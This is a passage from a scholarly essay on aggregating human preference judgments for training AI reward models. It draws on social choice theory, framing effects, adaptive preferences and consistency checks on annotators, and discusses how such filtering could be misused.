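Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit a reward, achieves this bound. It looks for a model whose responses would win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other permitted model. The guarantee for RLHF is weaker. If training can move the model all the way to the response with the highest Bradley-Terry reward, the distortion is at most 5.5. Practical RLHF limits how far the model may move from its starting point, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with η. Under some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, it has no upper limit.

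All the upper bounds assume that reports come from people's true utilities, with random noise of a known form. Halpern and colleagues state the same condition in their survey and call such comparisons "well-specified". Under this assumption, noise can be useful. If people picked the worst response over the best 10% of the time instead of 1%, the bound would improve from 2.34 to 1.37. This is because people in this model make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the frequency of their mistakes indicates how strongly they feel. Mistakes caused by confusing instructions don't provide this information.

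Nash learning also works with further random flips if they are equally common for every pair. A flip rate of e multiplies every response's margin of victory by 1 − 2e, so with enough comparisons the method finds the same model as before, and the bound still holds.

Suppose instead that everyone makes the same mistake. Their benchmark utility is 1 for answer A and 0.01 for answer B, but they value the two answers the other way round, like the ten annotators who missed the error in B. Nash learning will choose B. Its distortion is 1, the best possible score, when measured by the utilities behind the reports. But by the benchmark, people get a hundredth of the utility A would have given them, and the ratio of A's utility to B's grows without limit as B's benchmark utility approaches zero.

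## Can axioms be written that take account of where a preference came from?

The axioms were satisfied even though ten annotators missed the error in answer B, because the axioms apply to rules that receive only people's comparisons. A rule could receive other information, and economists have studied conditions that also depend on what people believed, how the choice looked to them, or which options they had.

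### The informational basis

Amartya Sen (2011), in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice*, compares methods of social choice by the information they use and ignore. Majority voting, for example, uses people's votes but ignores their wealth, their social standing and how strongly they feel. Axioms can exclude information too, as Sen (1977) argued in *On Weights and Measures*. Anonymity requires the same result when two voters swap ballots, so it rules out using voters' names. Sen and Williams likewise describe moral principles as requirements to ignore certain facts.

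The weakness therefore lies in the information that rules usually receive, not in axioms themselves. A rule can instead take the form F(p, e), where e is a record that comes with the profile p, such as what the annotators believed or which wording they saw. An axiom can then require different rewards for two groups with the same reports but different records. The earlier proof still applies to any two groups whose reports and records both match, however detailed the records are, unless the records include the benchmark preferences themselves.

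### Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

People sometimes agree on a choice only because they disagree about its consequences. Philippe Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. In his main example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a proposed bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some want the old way of life to disappear, and they expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and people to end it. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience.

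Mongin gives no figures, but these would fit his description if not building the bridge counts as 0 and the modernisers fear that a little comfort would help the old ways survive.

| | Modernisers | Traditionalists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bridge ends the old way of life | 50% | 10% |
| Value if it does | 10 | −10 |
| Value if it brings only convenience | −2 | 2 |
| Expected value of the bridge | 4 | 0.8 |

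If the two groups exchanged forecasts, the modernisers would expect −0.8 from the bridge and the traditionalists −4, so everyone would oppose it.

The same thing could happen in annotation. Two annotators might both prefer a reply that tells a user to confront their manager, one because they hope the user will keep the job and expect the conversation to help, the other because they hope the user will leave and expect it to go badly. Their comparisons are identical, so unanimity requires the reward to rank that reply higher.

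Mongin argues that a shared preference is not in itself a reason for society to act. An observer who wants to respect these people has to rely on their reasons, and their reasons conflict. Their agreement therefore doesn't settle whether the bridge is a good idea. The argument holds even if everyone in the example is rational.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, respond to a similar worry by weakening unanimity. They start with a bet between Ann, who thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill, who thinks the chance is one third. Each stakes a dollar and expects to get back about $1.33 on average. Both prefer to bet, but no single probability would make both of them expect a profit.

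Their condition adds a test for such cases. Everyone whom the choice affects must prefer x to y, and there must also be some single belief q under which all of them would still prefer x:

E_q[uᵢ(x)] > E_q[uᵢ(y)] for every person i whom the choice affects.

Here uᵢ is person i's utility, and E_q is the average outcome if q is true. For the bridge, let q be the chance that the old way of life ends. The modernisers gain on average only if q is above 1/6, and the traditionalists only if it is below 1/6, so the bridge fails.

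The test allows people to hold different beliefs if their agreement doesn't depend on the difference. In another of the paper's examples, an inventor gives her start-up a 90% chance of success and an investor gives it 30%. The investor would put in a million dollars for half the profits at either probability, so the deal passes. Applying the test requires knowing what people want but not what they believe, which would help a developer who can ask annotators about their aims more easily than about their forecasts.

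But the test doesn't help with the ten annotators. They all preferred the polished answer B because they thought it was correct, and that shared belief supports everyone's preference. The weakened axiom therefore still requires the reward to rank B above the correct answer. Gilboa and colleagues designed the axiom to be cautious, so it overrules a unanimous preference only when people's beliefs conflict and no single belief, true or false, could justify that preference for everyone.

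Gilboa and Schmeidler had proposed a stricter condition with Dov Samet in 2004, which applies unanimity only where people's beliefs about the options agree. It lets society average people's values and their probabilities separately, which full unanimity generally rules out. The ten annotators would meet this condition too.

Mongin considered a similar repair and rejected it, because even people who agree in their beliefs can mislead an observer. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing each other's. Each then says whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will say odd, since the other person probably drew black. If both say odd, an observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is two, which is even. Both reasoned correctly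 from what they knew, yet they agreed on a falsehood. Annotators who judge alone may be in the same position, because each may know something the others don't.

Mongin also extends his objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make people more comfortable. One group wants the first effect enough to put up with the second, and the other group feels the reverse. Mongin thinks their agreement to build the bridge still carries no weight. Gilboa and colleagues would accept it because they hold that tastes can't be mistaken. Their view seems better suited to annotation. One annotator may like a response for its accuracy and another for its brevity, and if such differences disqualified their agreement, the unanimity axiom would apply to few cases.

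Both approaches also assume that people have definite probabilities, which most annotators presumably lack. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the 2014 condition might be too narrow for people without them.

### Preferences that survive a change of frame

Economists have also added frames to the description of a choice. Ordinary theory starts with a set of alternatives A and the option a person picks from it. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) start instead with a pair made up of A and f, where f is the frame, not the aggregation rule. They identify when a single ranking can account for everything a person picks across all frames.

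When no single ranking can, Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, recommend keeping whatever is consistent. They write x P* y, meaning that x is unambiguously chosen over y, if

y is never chosen in any situation where x is also available.

Suppose an annotator compares three responses in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders.

| Pair | Her choice with the first response on the left | Her choice with the first response on the right | Result |
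|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | X | Y | Unranked |
| X or Z | X | X | X above Z |
| Y or Z | Y | Y | Y above Z |

She picks whichever of X and Y is on the left, so P* ranks both above Z but does not rank them against each other. A single reversal is enough to prevent a ranking, so P* would still not rank X and Y if she had picked X 99 times and Y once. Bradley-Terry training on those hundred choices would give X a reward about 4.6 higher than Y's.

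More data can therefore leave fewer pairs ranked. If an annotator with a firm preference clicks the wrong response 5% of the time, a pair has a 36% chance of staying ranked after 20 judgments and less than a 1% chance after 100. Bernheim and Rangel apply their rule to the choices that a theory of behaviour predicts, so an analyst could remove random slips beforehand, but that requires a model of the slips.

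They prove that P* never contains a cycle, and that no other ranking draws more distinctions without sometimes overruling a choice the person made. The proof that P* has no cycles requires choices from every finite set of options, but pairwise annotation supplies choices only from sets of two. An annotator who picks A over B, B over C and C over A in every frame would produce a cyclic P*.

P* can replace ordinary preference in the unanimity axiom:

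if x P* y for every annotator, then r(x) > r(y).

This version of the axiom disregards an agreement if anyone abandons it when the options are framed differently. If researchers had shown everyone both framings of the disease problem, the people who switched programmes between them would have left the two programmes unranked, so the axiom would have required nothing about how to rank them.

To use the axiom, someone has to decide what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would matter in the same way if somebody else chose for the person. A car's colour would, so it is a feature of the car, but the time at which the person chooses would not, so it is a frame. By this test, a response's position on the annotator's screen is a frame, but its length and confident tone are features of the response, because the user will experience them too. The axiom therefore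 does not protect against annotators mistaking confidence for accuracy.

The rule also doesn't cover missing facts. Bernheim and Rangel treat a person's information as part of the options, not as a frame, so a choice she makes after learning something doesn't count against an earlier one. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* objects to both theories of frames, arguing that a frame can itself affect how well off a person is. If so, treating the frame as irrelevant would leave out part of what the choice was about.

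### Elster's condition as an axiom over two profiles

Elster's no-reversal condition deals with adaptation by comparing what the same person prefers under different sets of options. As he stated it, the condition applies to preferences, not to rules for combining them. But we can build an axiom from it by giving the rule two profiles. Let p₁ contain the annotators' preferences when their feasible set is S₁, and p₂ the same people's preferences when it is S₂. The axiom could then say:

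if every annotator has x P₁ y and none has y P₂ x, then r(x) > r(y),

and the same with the two profiles exchanged.

The man in Elster's camp example preferred being a civilian to being a prisoner both times, so the axiom requires that ranking. Both of his reversals involved being a guard, so the axiom doesn't constrain where the reward ranks being a guard. A reward that ranked it first would satisfy the axiom, even though he ranked it last when he was free.

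The two-profile axiom requires the same people's judgments under two sets of options, and the developer must know what each person believed was possible at the time. Choices don't reveal how people rank options they can't have, so someone has to ask them. P* requires less information because it uses only choices among available options, but this means it can't detect that a prisoner has stopped caring about freedom. The two-profile axiom also discards a preference that changed because someone learned something.

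### Incomplete rankings and extra data

These axioms leave more pairs unranked, but a learned reward gives every response a score. The ordinary fitting procedure orders the pairs that the axioms don't cover, and the problematic preference can still decide that order. In the example with X and Y, a developer who showed X on the left more often than on the right would probably get a reward that favoured X.

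A weaker axiom is also easier to satisfy. Suppose a reward misranks 10 of 100 unanimous pairs. If a framing test then removes 40 of the pairs, including 8 of the 10 errors, the violation rate falls from 10% to 3.3% even though the reward hasn't changed.

Ordinary annotation rarely supplies the data to test even simple frames. Showing each annotator every pair in both orders doubles the work, and covering every combination of ten such two-way features would require 1,024 versions of each pair. Randomising the order across annotators takes much less work and shows how order affects the group's average choice, but computing P* requires both answers from the same person. An annotator who answers twice may also remember her first answer and repeat it to seem consistent.

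If too few pairs remain ranked, Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to drop choices made in situations where people are confused or manipulated. They prefer objective reasons for doing so, but their example shows how hard these can be to find. A person may choose one thing a day in advance and another when the moment comes. Some would trust the earlier choice because it was free of temptation, and others the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that an analyst cannot tell from the choices alone which view is right.

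### Why more behaviour is not enough

Even if a developer could learn what an annotator would choose in every frame and from every set of options, Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result would apply, because it assumes that the observer knows everything the person would do.

Even a complete record of a person's behaviour is consistent with any goals, if we assume suitable biases. For example, three explanations would predict every choice of an annotator who always picks the response on the left. She may like responses on the left, she may dislike them and choose the wrong one every time, or she may want good responses but have a strong position bias.

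Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does, some goal that fits the person's behaviour would make the machine's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Their poker example shows how different combinations of beliefs and desires can lead to the same decision. Alice holds a very strong hand, but Bob bets as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. We could tell the two apart by looking at how she reached her decision, but only if we know which parts of her thinking represent the cards, Bob and the money.

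Researchers can get around the result by adding assumptions. Some earlier researchers assumed that people have particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, and inferred the strength of the bias together with the person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe an anonymous 2019 paper with a method for learning the biases themselves. The method relied on the assumptions that people are close to rational apart from random errors and that researchers can study how people plan in tasks where their goals are known. The driving game with fixed points was such a task, but a developer would still have to assume that people's biases in the game carry over to judging chatbot responses.

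A small example shows how much an assumption can add. Suppose an annotator picks X over Y 80% of the time when X is on the left and 40% of the time when it is on the right. P* leaves the pair unranked. Now assume that being on the left adds a fixed amount k to a response's apparent reward and has no value in itself. If d is the true reward gap between X and Y, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

d + k = log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, and d − k = log(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41.

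So d is about 0.49 and k about 0.90, which means she prefers X and has a sizeable position bias. But her choices also fit two other readings. Someone who trusted only her answers with X on the left would put the gap at 1.39, and someone who trusted only her answers with X on the right would put Y ahead.

Most people would find the first assumption much more plausible, since nobody has a reason to value the left side of a screen. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about each other's mistakes, which makes some biases fairly easy to correct. But this agreement has limits. American and Indian participants in one study they cite explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's views of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

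### Axiomatic Choice and wider frameworks

Social choice theorists can write formal axioms that take account of where a preference came from. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, define a decision as a profile, a rule and the outcome the rule produces from that profile. An axiom is any division of decisions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A profile can be any kind of object, so it could include annotators' beliefs, the frames they saw and their feasible sets.

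A requirement that every annotator judge each pair in both orders would be what Abramowitz and Mattei call a structural axiom, one that depends only on the profile. Their standard example is a quorum. If a profile fails such an axiom, no rule can produce an acceptable decision from it, so the developer has to collect new reports. The unanimity axiom based on P* instead links the profile to the outcome, so it can constrain the reward even when some pairs fail the framing test.

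The framework also shows a problem with choosing the rule by where the reports came from. Suppose a developer promises to use Borda when reports pass a framing test and the Copeland rule when they fail. The outcome on each profile matches the promised rule, but the procedure as a whole is neither Borda nor Copeland. Someone who insisted on Borda for every profile would therefore be wrong to accept the assurance that the developer "used Borda". Abramowitz and Mattei prove that a procedure built from an axiom can even produce decisions that violate that axiom, which they call the Decision-Evaluation Paradox. The paradox can't arise if the axiom depends only on the profile and the outcome, as the P* version of unanimity does.

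*Axiomatic Choice* therefore provides a language for axioms about where preferences came from, but it doesn't propose any. It also doesn't explain how to obtain the extra information or how to decide which beliefs and frames are defective. If its profiles contain only comparisons, the original proof applies unchanged.

In 2026, Kanwal and Tran proposed a limit on how far an AI system may shift people's preferences. This comes close to an axiom that takes account of where a preference came from, though they present it as a constraint on the system. Because the limit compares preferences with a baseline, it covers influence that shifts everyone's preferences in the same direction, which a test of unanimity within one profile would miss.

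Nobody can observe the same people with and without the system at the same time, but a developer could give the system to a randomly chosen half of the annotators and compare their later judgments with those of the other half. The difference would show how far the system had moved the group on average, but not which annotators had changed their minds or whether they had learned something.

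## Can corrupted reports be found or repaired before they are aggregated, and who decides?

A developer could run several tests before combining any reports, such as giving an AI system to a random half of the annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues want such tests to become routine. In reply to people who think them unnecessary because errors average out, they say that the effect of a question's wording may not. Carelessness, which others blame and attention checks should catch, can't fully explain inconsistent answers, because these also come from people who pass the checks and judge clear cases reliably, and they vary with the wording and the subject.

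Another objection is that human preferences will matter less as developers train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this may happen but point out that developers still rely on human judgment for safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They also concede that nobody knows how common invalid responses are across training datasets, or how much they harm trained models. Most datasets can't be used to find out, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

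### What each check can reveal

Each check tests whether reports differ with one feature of the situation, either by changing that feature or by comparing answers where it already differs. It therefore misses any fault that doesn't depend on that feature.

| Check | What the developer does | Fault it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat an item | Shows the same person the same pair later | Guessing, or having no opinion | A mistake the person makes both times |
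| Reword an item | Asks the same thing in different words | Answers that depend on wording | A fault that affects both wordings |
| Change the order | Swaps the responses, or moves the item | Position bias, effects of fatigue | A fault unrelated to position |
| Compare related items | Looks for a coherent view across items about one value | Having no settled view | A coherent view that rests on a false belief |
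| Compare groups' interpretations | Looks for items that similar people in different groups answer differently | Different readings of a word such as "helpful" | A misreading that every group shares |
| Supply missing facts | Provides evidence or the later outcome, then asks again | Ignorance | Facts that the developer also lacks |
| Vary the options | Asks again after people's real options change | Adaptation | Adaptation that outlasts the change |
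| Randomise exposure to the AI system | Lets only a random half use it | Influence on the group's average | Influence from before the test, and which individuals changed |

Psychologists use differential item functioning to compare how groups interpret the same items. They match people from different groups who give similar answers overall, then look for individual items on which they still differ. Suppose two groups agree on nearly every comparison about helpfulness, but one strongly prefers the comforting reply whenever a user is grieving. The groups may understand "helpful" differently, or they may disagree about what a grieving person needs. Interviews can help separate these explanations. The matching is reliable only if it uses a set of items that both groups interpret the same way.

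Giving annotators facts can distort their reports in a new way. If a note says which response is correct, annotators may defer to it, as people did with the AI's verdict in the fact-checking experiment. A developer who wants to know what annotators would think with more information should therefore show them the evidence without a verdict.

### Why a stable adaptive preference passes

Ghafouri and colleagues state the logic of the consistency checks formally. Let θ stand for an annotator's preference on item x, with θ = ∅ if she has none, and let r(x, c) be what she reports under conditions c, such as a particular wording or time. If c₁ and c₂ ask the same thing, then

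P(r(x, c₁) = r(x, c₂) | θ ≠ ∅) ≈ 1.

If a person has a preference, her answers to the same question under two wordings or orders should nearly always match. Frequent mismatches suggest that she has no preference or that the conditions distorted her answers. But an adaptive preference is still a preference, so someone who holds one will give the same answer under any wording or order that leaves her circumstances unchanged, and the formula doesn't include the preference's origin.

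Nussbaum recounts Sen's example of a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Great Bengal Famine. Among the widowers, 45.6% called their health "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows as a group were especially deprived of food and care. (A later retelling gives the widowers' figure as 48.5%.) A widow who had come to regard her condition as normal would presumably have given the same answer a week later, or to a reworded question, and her answers about food and medicine would probably have fitted the same pattern. We can detect the fault only by comparing her report with her actual health, or by asking her again after she has had enough to eat for some time.

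Consistency checks can even give adaptive preferences more influence. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each annotator's data by a reliability score. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators choose response A and have a reliability of 0.8, while 45 choose B out of long-settled resignation and have a reliability of 1. A's weighted total is 44 and B's is 45, so B leads although most annotators chose A.

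### What the checks cost

The cheapest plan Ghafouri and colleagues describe repeats 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. Repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, which is enough to detect guessing but not to judge individuals precisely. If a developer keeps only annotators who repeat their own choice on at least 14 of 20 pairs, about 6% of people who guess will pass, and about 9% of people who are consistent 80% of the time will fail. The rule would also exclude nearly half of the people who repeat their choices 68% of the time, the average rate in the small three-day study of chatbot responses.

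A more thorough plan adds reworded versions of 10–15% of the items, for a stated overhead of 15–25%. The overhead in the worked example is only 7–10%, mainly because different annotators see different wordings, which requires no extra judgments. The example also allows two to four hours of skilled work to write 1,000 pairs of equivalent wordings, or at most about 14 seconds per pair. That is surely too little, since a slight change of meaning would invalidate the check. Ghafouri and colleagues list "how harmful" and "how dangerous" a prompt is as a valid pair, but people could reasonably answer those questions differently.

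The fullest of the three plans adds at least 50% to the cost. Under it, the same annotators judge 20–30% of the items again after one or two weeks, and researchers compare groups and interview 10 to 20 people. None of the plans includes supplying missing facts, changing people's options or randomising their exposure to an AI system.

Those checks may cost far more. A developer would need about 39,000 people in each half of the experiment, each judging one pair, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a system has moved 1% of people from one response to the other, starting from an even split. If the system had moved 5%, about 1,600 in each half would be enough. The people without the system would also have to avoid similar chatbots, perhaps for months.

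We don't yet know whether filtering or weighting reports by these checks improves a reward model. The closest positive result is from Liang and colleagues' experiment with shopping advice, which gave simulated customers missing facts instead of filtering out inconsistent people.

Testing a filter also requires a standard that doesn't come from the filter. A reward trained on consistent annotators will probably predict the choices of other consistent annotators better, but this doesn't show that it is a better reward. For factual questions, a developer can compare the reward's rankings with answers that experts have verified. For questions about harm or fairness, it isn't clear what could serve as the standard.

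### Filtering by truth, malice or self-censorship

A developer who suspects a report can correct or exclude it. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi, whose proposal Nussbaum examines, held that people's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them. But he distinguished manifest preferences, which people's behaviour reveals, from true ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He thought society should count only true preferences, and should exclude even those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, so the hostile part of someone's personality has no claim to be considered, although the person remains a member of the moral community.

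Applying the test of true preferences to annotation would change some reports. If ten annotators prefer the polished answer B because they missed its error, a developer who knows about the error could record a preference for A. But a developer who can do this reliably for every pair hardly needs the annotators' views on accuracy. The correction is most useful when experts can check a sample and use it to find the kinds of error that annotators usually miss.

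Excluding malicious preferences would mean removing reports, which can change what an axiom requires. If nine annotators prefer A, and a tenth prefers B only because it insults a group he hates, removing his report makes the preference for A unanimous. The unanimity axiom, which did not apply while his report was included, then requires the reward to rank A above B.

Nussbaum objects that Harsanyi's test depends on values he never states, since he doesn't say which state of mind suits rational choice. Women in India said they gained confidence from videos of women like themselves learning new skills, and this looks like an improvement in their preferences. But videos can also teach women that they belong at home or deserve abuse, and we wouldn't call the resulting preferences truer. Nussbaum concludes that we approve of the first kind of video because we already value self-respect and economic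 independence. By contrast, Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that excluding rash or excited choices makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom.

*Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010; first published in 1986) starts from the same problem, that a theory based only on satisfaction can't distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging that person's sadism. The usual remedy is to give people rights, which rule out certain outcomes however many people want them. Goodin prefers to filter preferences before they enter the decision. A developer who forbids a model to produce insults is filtering outcomes, and annotators' malice can still influence how the reward ranks the remaining responses. Ignoring malicious reports would also prevent that influence.

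Goodin hoped to find grounds for such filtering within people's own wider preferences, and thought people already censor themselves to some extent when they take part in collective decisions. A developer could encourage this by asking annotators to report only preferences they would defend to the people affected. It could also show annotators their own conflicting answers and let them decide which should count. This leaves the decision with the annotator, but it works only if she can recognise the fault in her preferences, and the widow who thinks her health is normal cannot.

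### Changing preferences through discussion

Discussion may also repair preferences by changing them before anyone counts them. Elster takes this idea from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and reconstructs it in two steps. First, people in a public debate can't argue for a policy simply because it benefits them, so they have to appeal to the common good. Second, people who keep appealing to the common good will eventually come to care about it. Elster warns that this change must happen because people are persuaded by good reasons. If they change only to relieve the discomfort of saying what they don't believe, their new preferences are no more autonomous than the fox's.

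Elster was largely sympathetic to this view but raised seven objections:

- Requiring people to take part may be paternalistic, and those who choose to take part are mostly privileged.
- People may hold different ultimate values, so even unlimited discussion might not bring agreement.
- Time is limited in any case, so someone still has to aggregate the views that remain.
- A little discussion can be worse than none if it makes only some people set their own interests aside.
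- Groups can reinforce their members' biases.
- Agreement may come from conformity. Elster would trust a decision more if a minority had voted against it.
- People may sincerely adopt whatever theory of the common good happens to favour them.

The worries about bias and conformity matter most for a learned reward, because discussion can turn scattered errors into shared ones. Suppose five annotators each have a 70% chance of judging a pair correctly. If they judge independently, the majority is right 84% of the time, and all five are wrong 0.2% of the time. If they talk first and everyone adopts the first speaker's view, all five are right 70% of the time and wrong 30% of the time. The unanimity axiom would then apply to every pair, including those the annotators misjudged.

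Evidence that discussion improves judgments of AI output is limited. People in the debate study described earlier judged better after hearing both sides, but the questions had correct answers, so the study doesn't show whether discussion would undo adaptation or malice. Nasipuri and colleagues used records from a real deliberation, but they tested how well a reward respected the participants' rankings, not whether deliberating had made those rankings sounder.

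A developer could test for conformity by recording each annotator's choice privately before and after a discussion, and comparing both with the choices of people who only read the same arguments. If the annotators who talked moved towards their group's majority and the readers did not, conformity would be the likely cause.

### The charge of paternalism

Elster also states the main objection to all such repairs. A social choice theorist can agree that spiteful and adaptive preferences are bad and still insist on counting them. The theorist argues that any institution with the power to remove them would come to serve the private purposes of people who want power, which would be worse than counting the preferences.

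The charge is especially strong against AI developers, because they have a commercial stake in what their models learn and annotators can't vote them out. They therefore can't use the defense sometimes made of government paternalism, that officials have no personal stake in citizens' choices and that voters can remove them. Developers can also nearly always find a respectable reason to doubt a report, since everyone lacks some facts and has adapted to something, and more and more people have used a chatbot.

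An axiomatic audit wouldn't expose the misuse. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A and 40 prefer B, a developer who wants B can discard 21 of the 60 as unreliable. B then leads by 40 to 39, and a reward that ranks B first satisfies majority consistency on the reports that remain.

Filtering may also most affect people who already have little influence, because deprivation is the usual evidence that a preference is adaptive. Privileged people adapt too. Nussbaum notes that people used to being looked after may feel unusually dissatisfied when nobody looks after them. But developers are probably less likely to look for distortion in privileged people's answers.

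The objection assumes that censorship is the only alternative to counting preferences as they are, and that censorship is always wrong. Elster's discussion of debate challenges the first assumption, and Goodin's proposal of self-censorship the second. Neither reply helps much with people who don't take part in the debate or can't see the fault in their own preferences.

Nussbaum replies that leaving preferences alone isn't neutral. Following the legal theorist Cass Sunstein, she points out that laws and institutions shape what people want, so those wants can't by themselves justify the same laws and institutions. Developers similarly shape reports by choosing the annotators, the wording and the pairs before any report exists. But this reply shows only that developers already have power over the reports, not that giving them more would be safe.

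She also denies that recognising adaptive preferences is a colonial habit. Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, wrote from a British prison that Indians had learned to think like servants in a country house, hoping at most for promotion. He considered recognising this part of the struggle for independence. His example is a good answer to the claim that only outsiders diagnose adaptation, but Nehru was criticising a mentality he said he shared, which is different from a company discarding other people's answers.

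Nussbaum's main safeguard is to guarantee people opportunities without making anyone use them. She describes Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil but firmly opposed making all women wear it. Annotation has no obvious counterpart. If a developer discards an annotator's report, that annotator loses her influence on the reward, and everyone who uses the model gets the result.

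### Setting a preference aside without insulting its holder

The philosopher Serene Khader objects to treating deprived people as defective agents. A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat may be acting rationally, because she cares more about them or expects them to support her later. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) builds on this point by separating two reasons to distrust a preference. A preference is "well-being adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what is good for the person, and "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to.

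The fox's preference is only well-being adaptive. He would be better off wanting and getting the grapes, but nobody owes them to him. The widow's preference is only justice adaptive. It may serve her interests in a terrible situation, but it doesn't show that she, or any other widow, is entitled to less food. Someone who has grown attached to a kidnapper has a preference that is adaptive in both senses.

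The paper identifies justice-adaptive preferences by whether people had a central opportunity when they came to reject it. A monk who gave up a comfortable life may have a reliable view of its value, while a woman who never had the chance of one may not, even if both say the same thing. For a person's view to count, the paper requires only that they had the opportunity, whereas Nussbaum requires them to value it.

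This is partly a response to the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who argued that Nussbaum's approach would dismiss disabled people who value their lives as they are. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* replies that being deaf or blind doesn't in itself remove any central opportunity. Deaf people, for example, may lack suitable education or work, but largely because societies don't accommodate them. When they have these opportunities, their views count like anyone else's. A deaf person who thinks meaningful work is unimportant because they have never had access to it may be perfectly rational, but that opinion shouldn't determine what other people are owed.

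The paper reaches a harder conclusion about conditions such as severe paralysis, which remove a central opportunity whatever society does. If people with such a condition said mobility wasn't essential to a good life, their view could not remove it from the list of things everyone is owed. The paper suggests that few people hold such views and maintains that holding them isn't irrational. Still, these people could never meet the test, however carefully they had thought. Someone also has to decide which opportunities are central before knowing whose opinions to consult, so some circularity remains, though less than in Nussbaum's version.

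A developer can exclude an annotator's report for one purpose and still use it for another. An annotator without access to good work might prefer replies that never mention careers. Her report may be good evidence of how a chatbot should talk to her but poor evidence of what it should offer everyone, so the developer could use it to personalise her replies and leave it out of the general reward.

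### Dropping inconsistent annotators from harm ratings

In PluriHarms, removing the less consistent annotators changed many majority verdicts about whether a prompt was harmful. A developer might apply the same filter because some ratings may express no opinion at all, and those can be discarded without silencing anyone. Ghafouri and colleagues also found no sizeable link between inconsistency and any personal characteristic they measured, including race, sex, education, income and politics. The filter therefore would not obviously exclude a particular group, though with 97 annotators in that analysis they couldn't rule out small effects.

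But the filter removes half of the annotators, and Ghafouri and colleagues found no natural gap between good and bad annotators at which a developer could set the cutoff. Those who remain tend to give higher harm ratings, so a company that wanted a cautious model could present the filter as quality control. A company that wanted a permissive model could instead drop people who rate nearly everything as harmful, arguing that they don't distinguish between prompts.

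Inconsistency also seems to depend more on the theme than on the person. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the unexplained variation in inconsistency, and stable differences between people account for about a ninth. Filtering out inconsistent people therefore mostly misses the source of the problem. Dropping the difficult themes would target it better, but the reward would then be learned without data on those themes, and users would still ask the model about them.

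The argument from *What are Adaptive Preferences?* doesn't justify this filter, because inconsistent annotators haven't necessarily missed any opportunity. The filter would be justified only if their answers didn't measure an opinion. PluriHarms can't show that, since someone who gives very different ratings to different prompts on one theme may see differences between them.

A more defensible procedure would be to repeat some prompts and show annotators any large conflict between their own ratings. They could then correct a slip, choose between the two ratings or say that they have no opinion. The developer would discard only the answers that people withdrew, under rules fixed before anyone knew how the exclusions would change the verdicts, and would publish the results with and without those answers. This would give the developer much less room to pick the outcome. It would not catch an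 annotator who has come to regard some kind of abuse as normal and rates it harmless every time.
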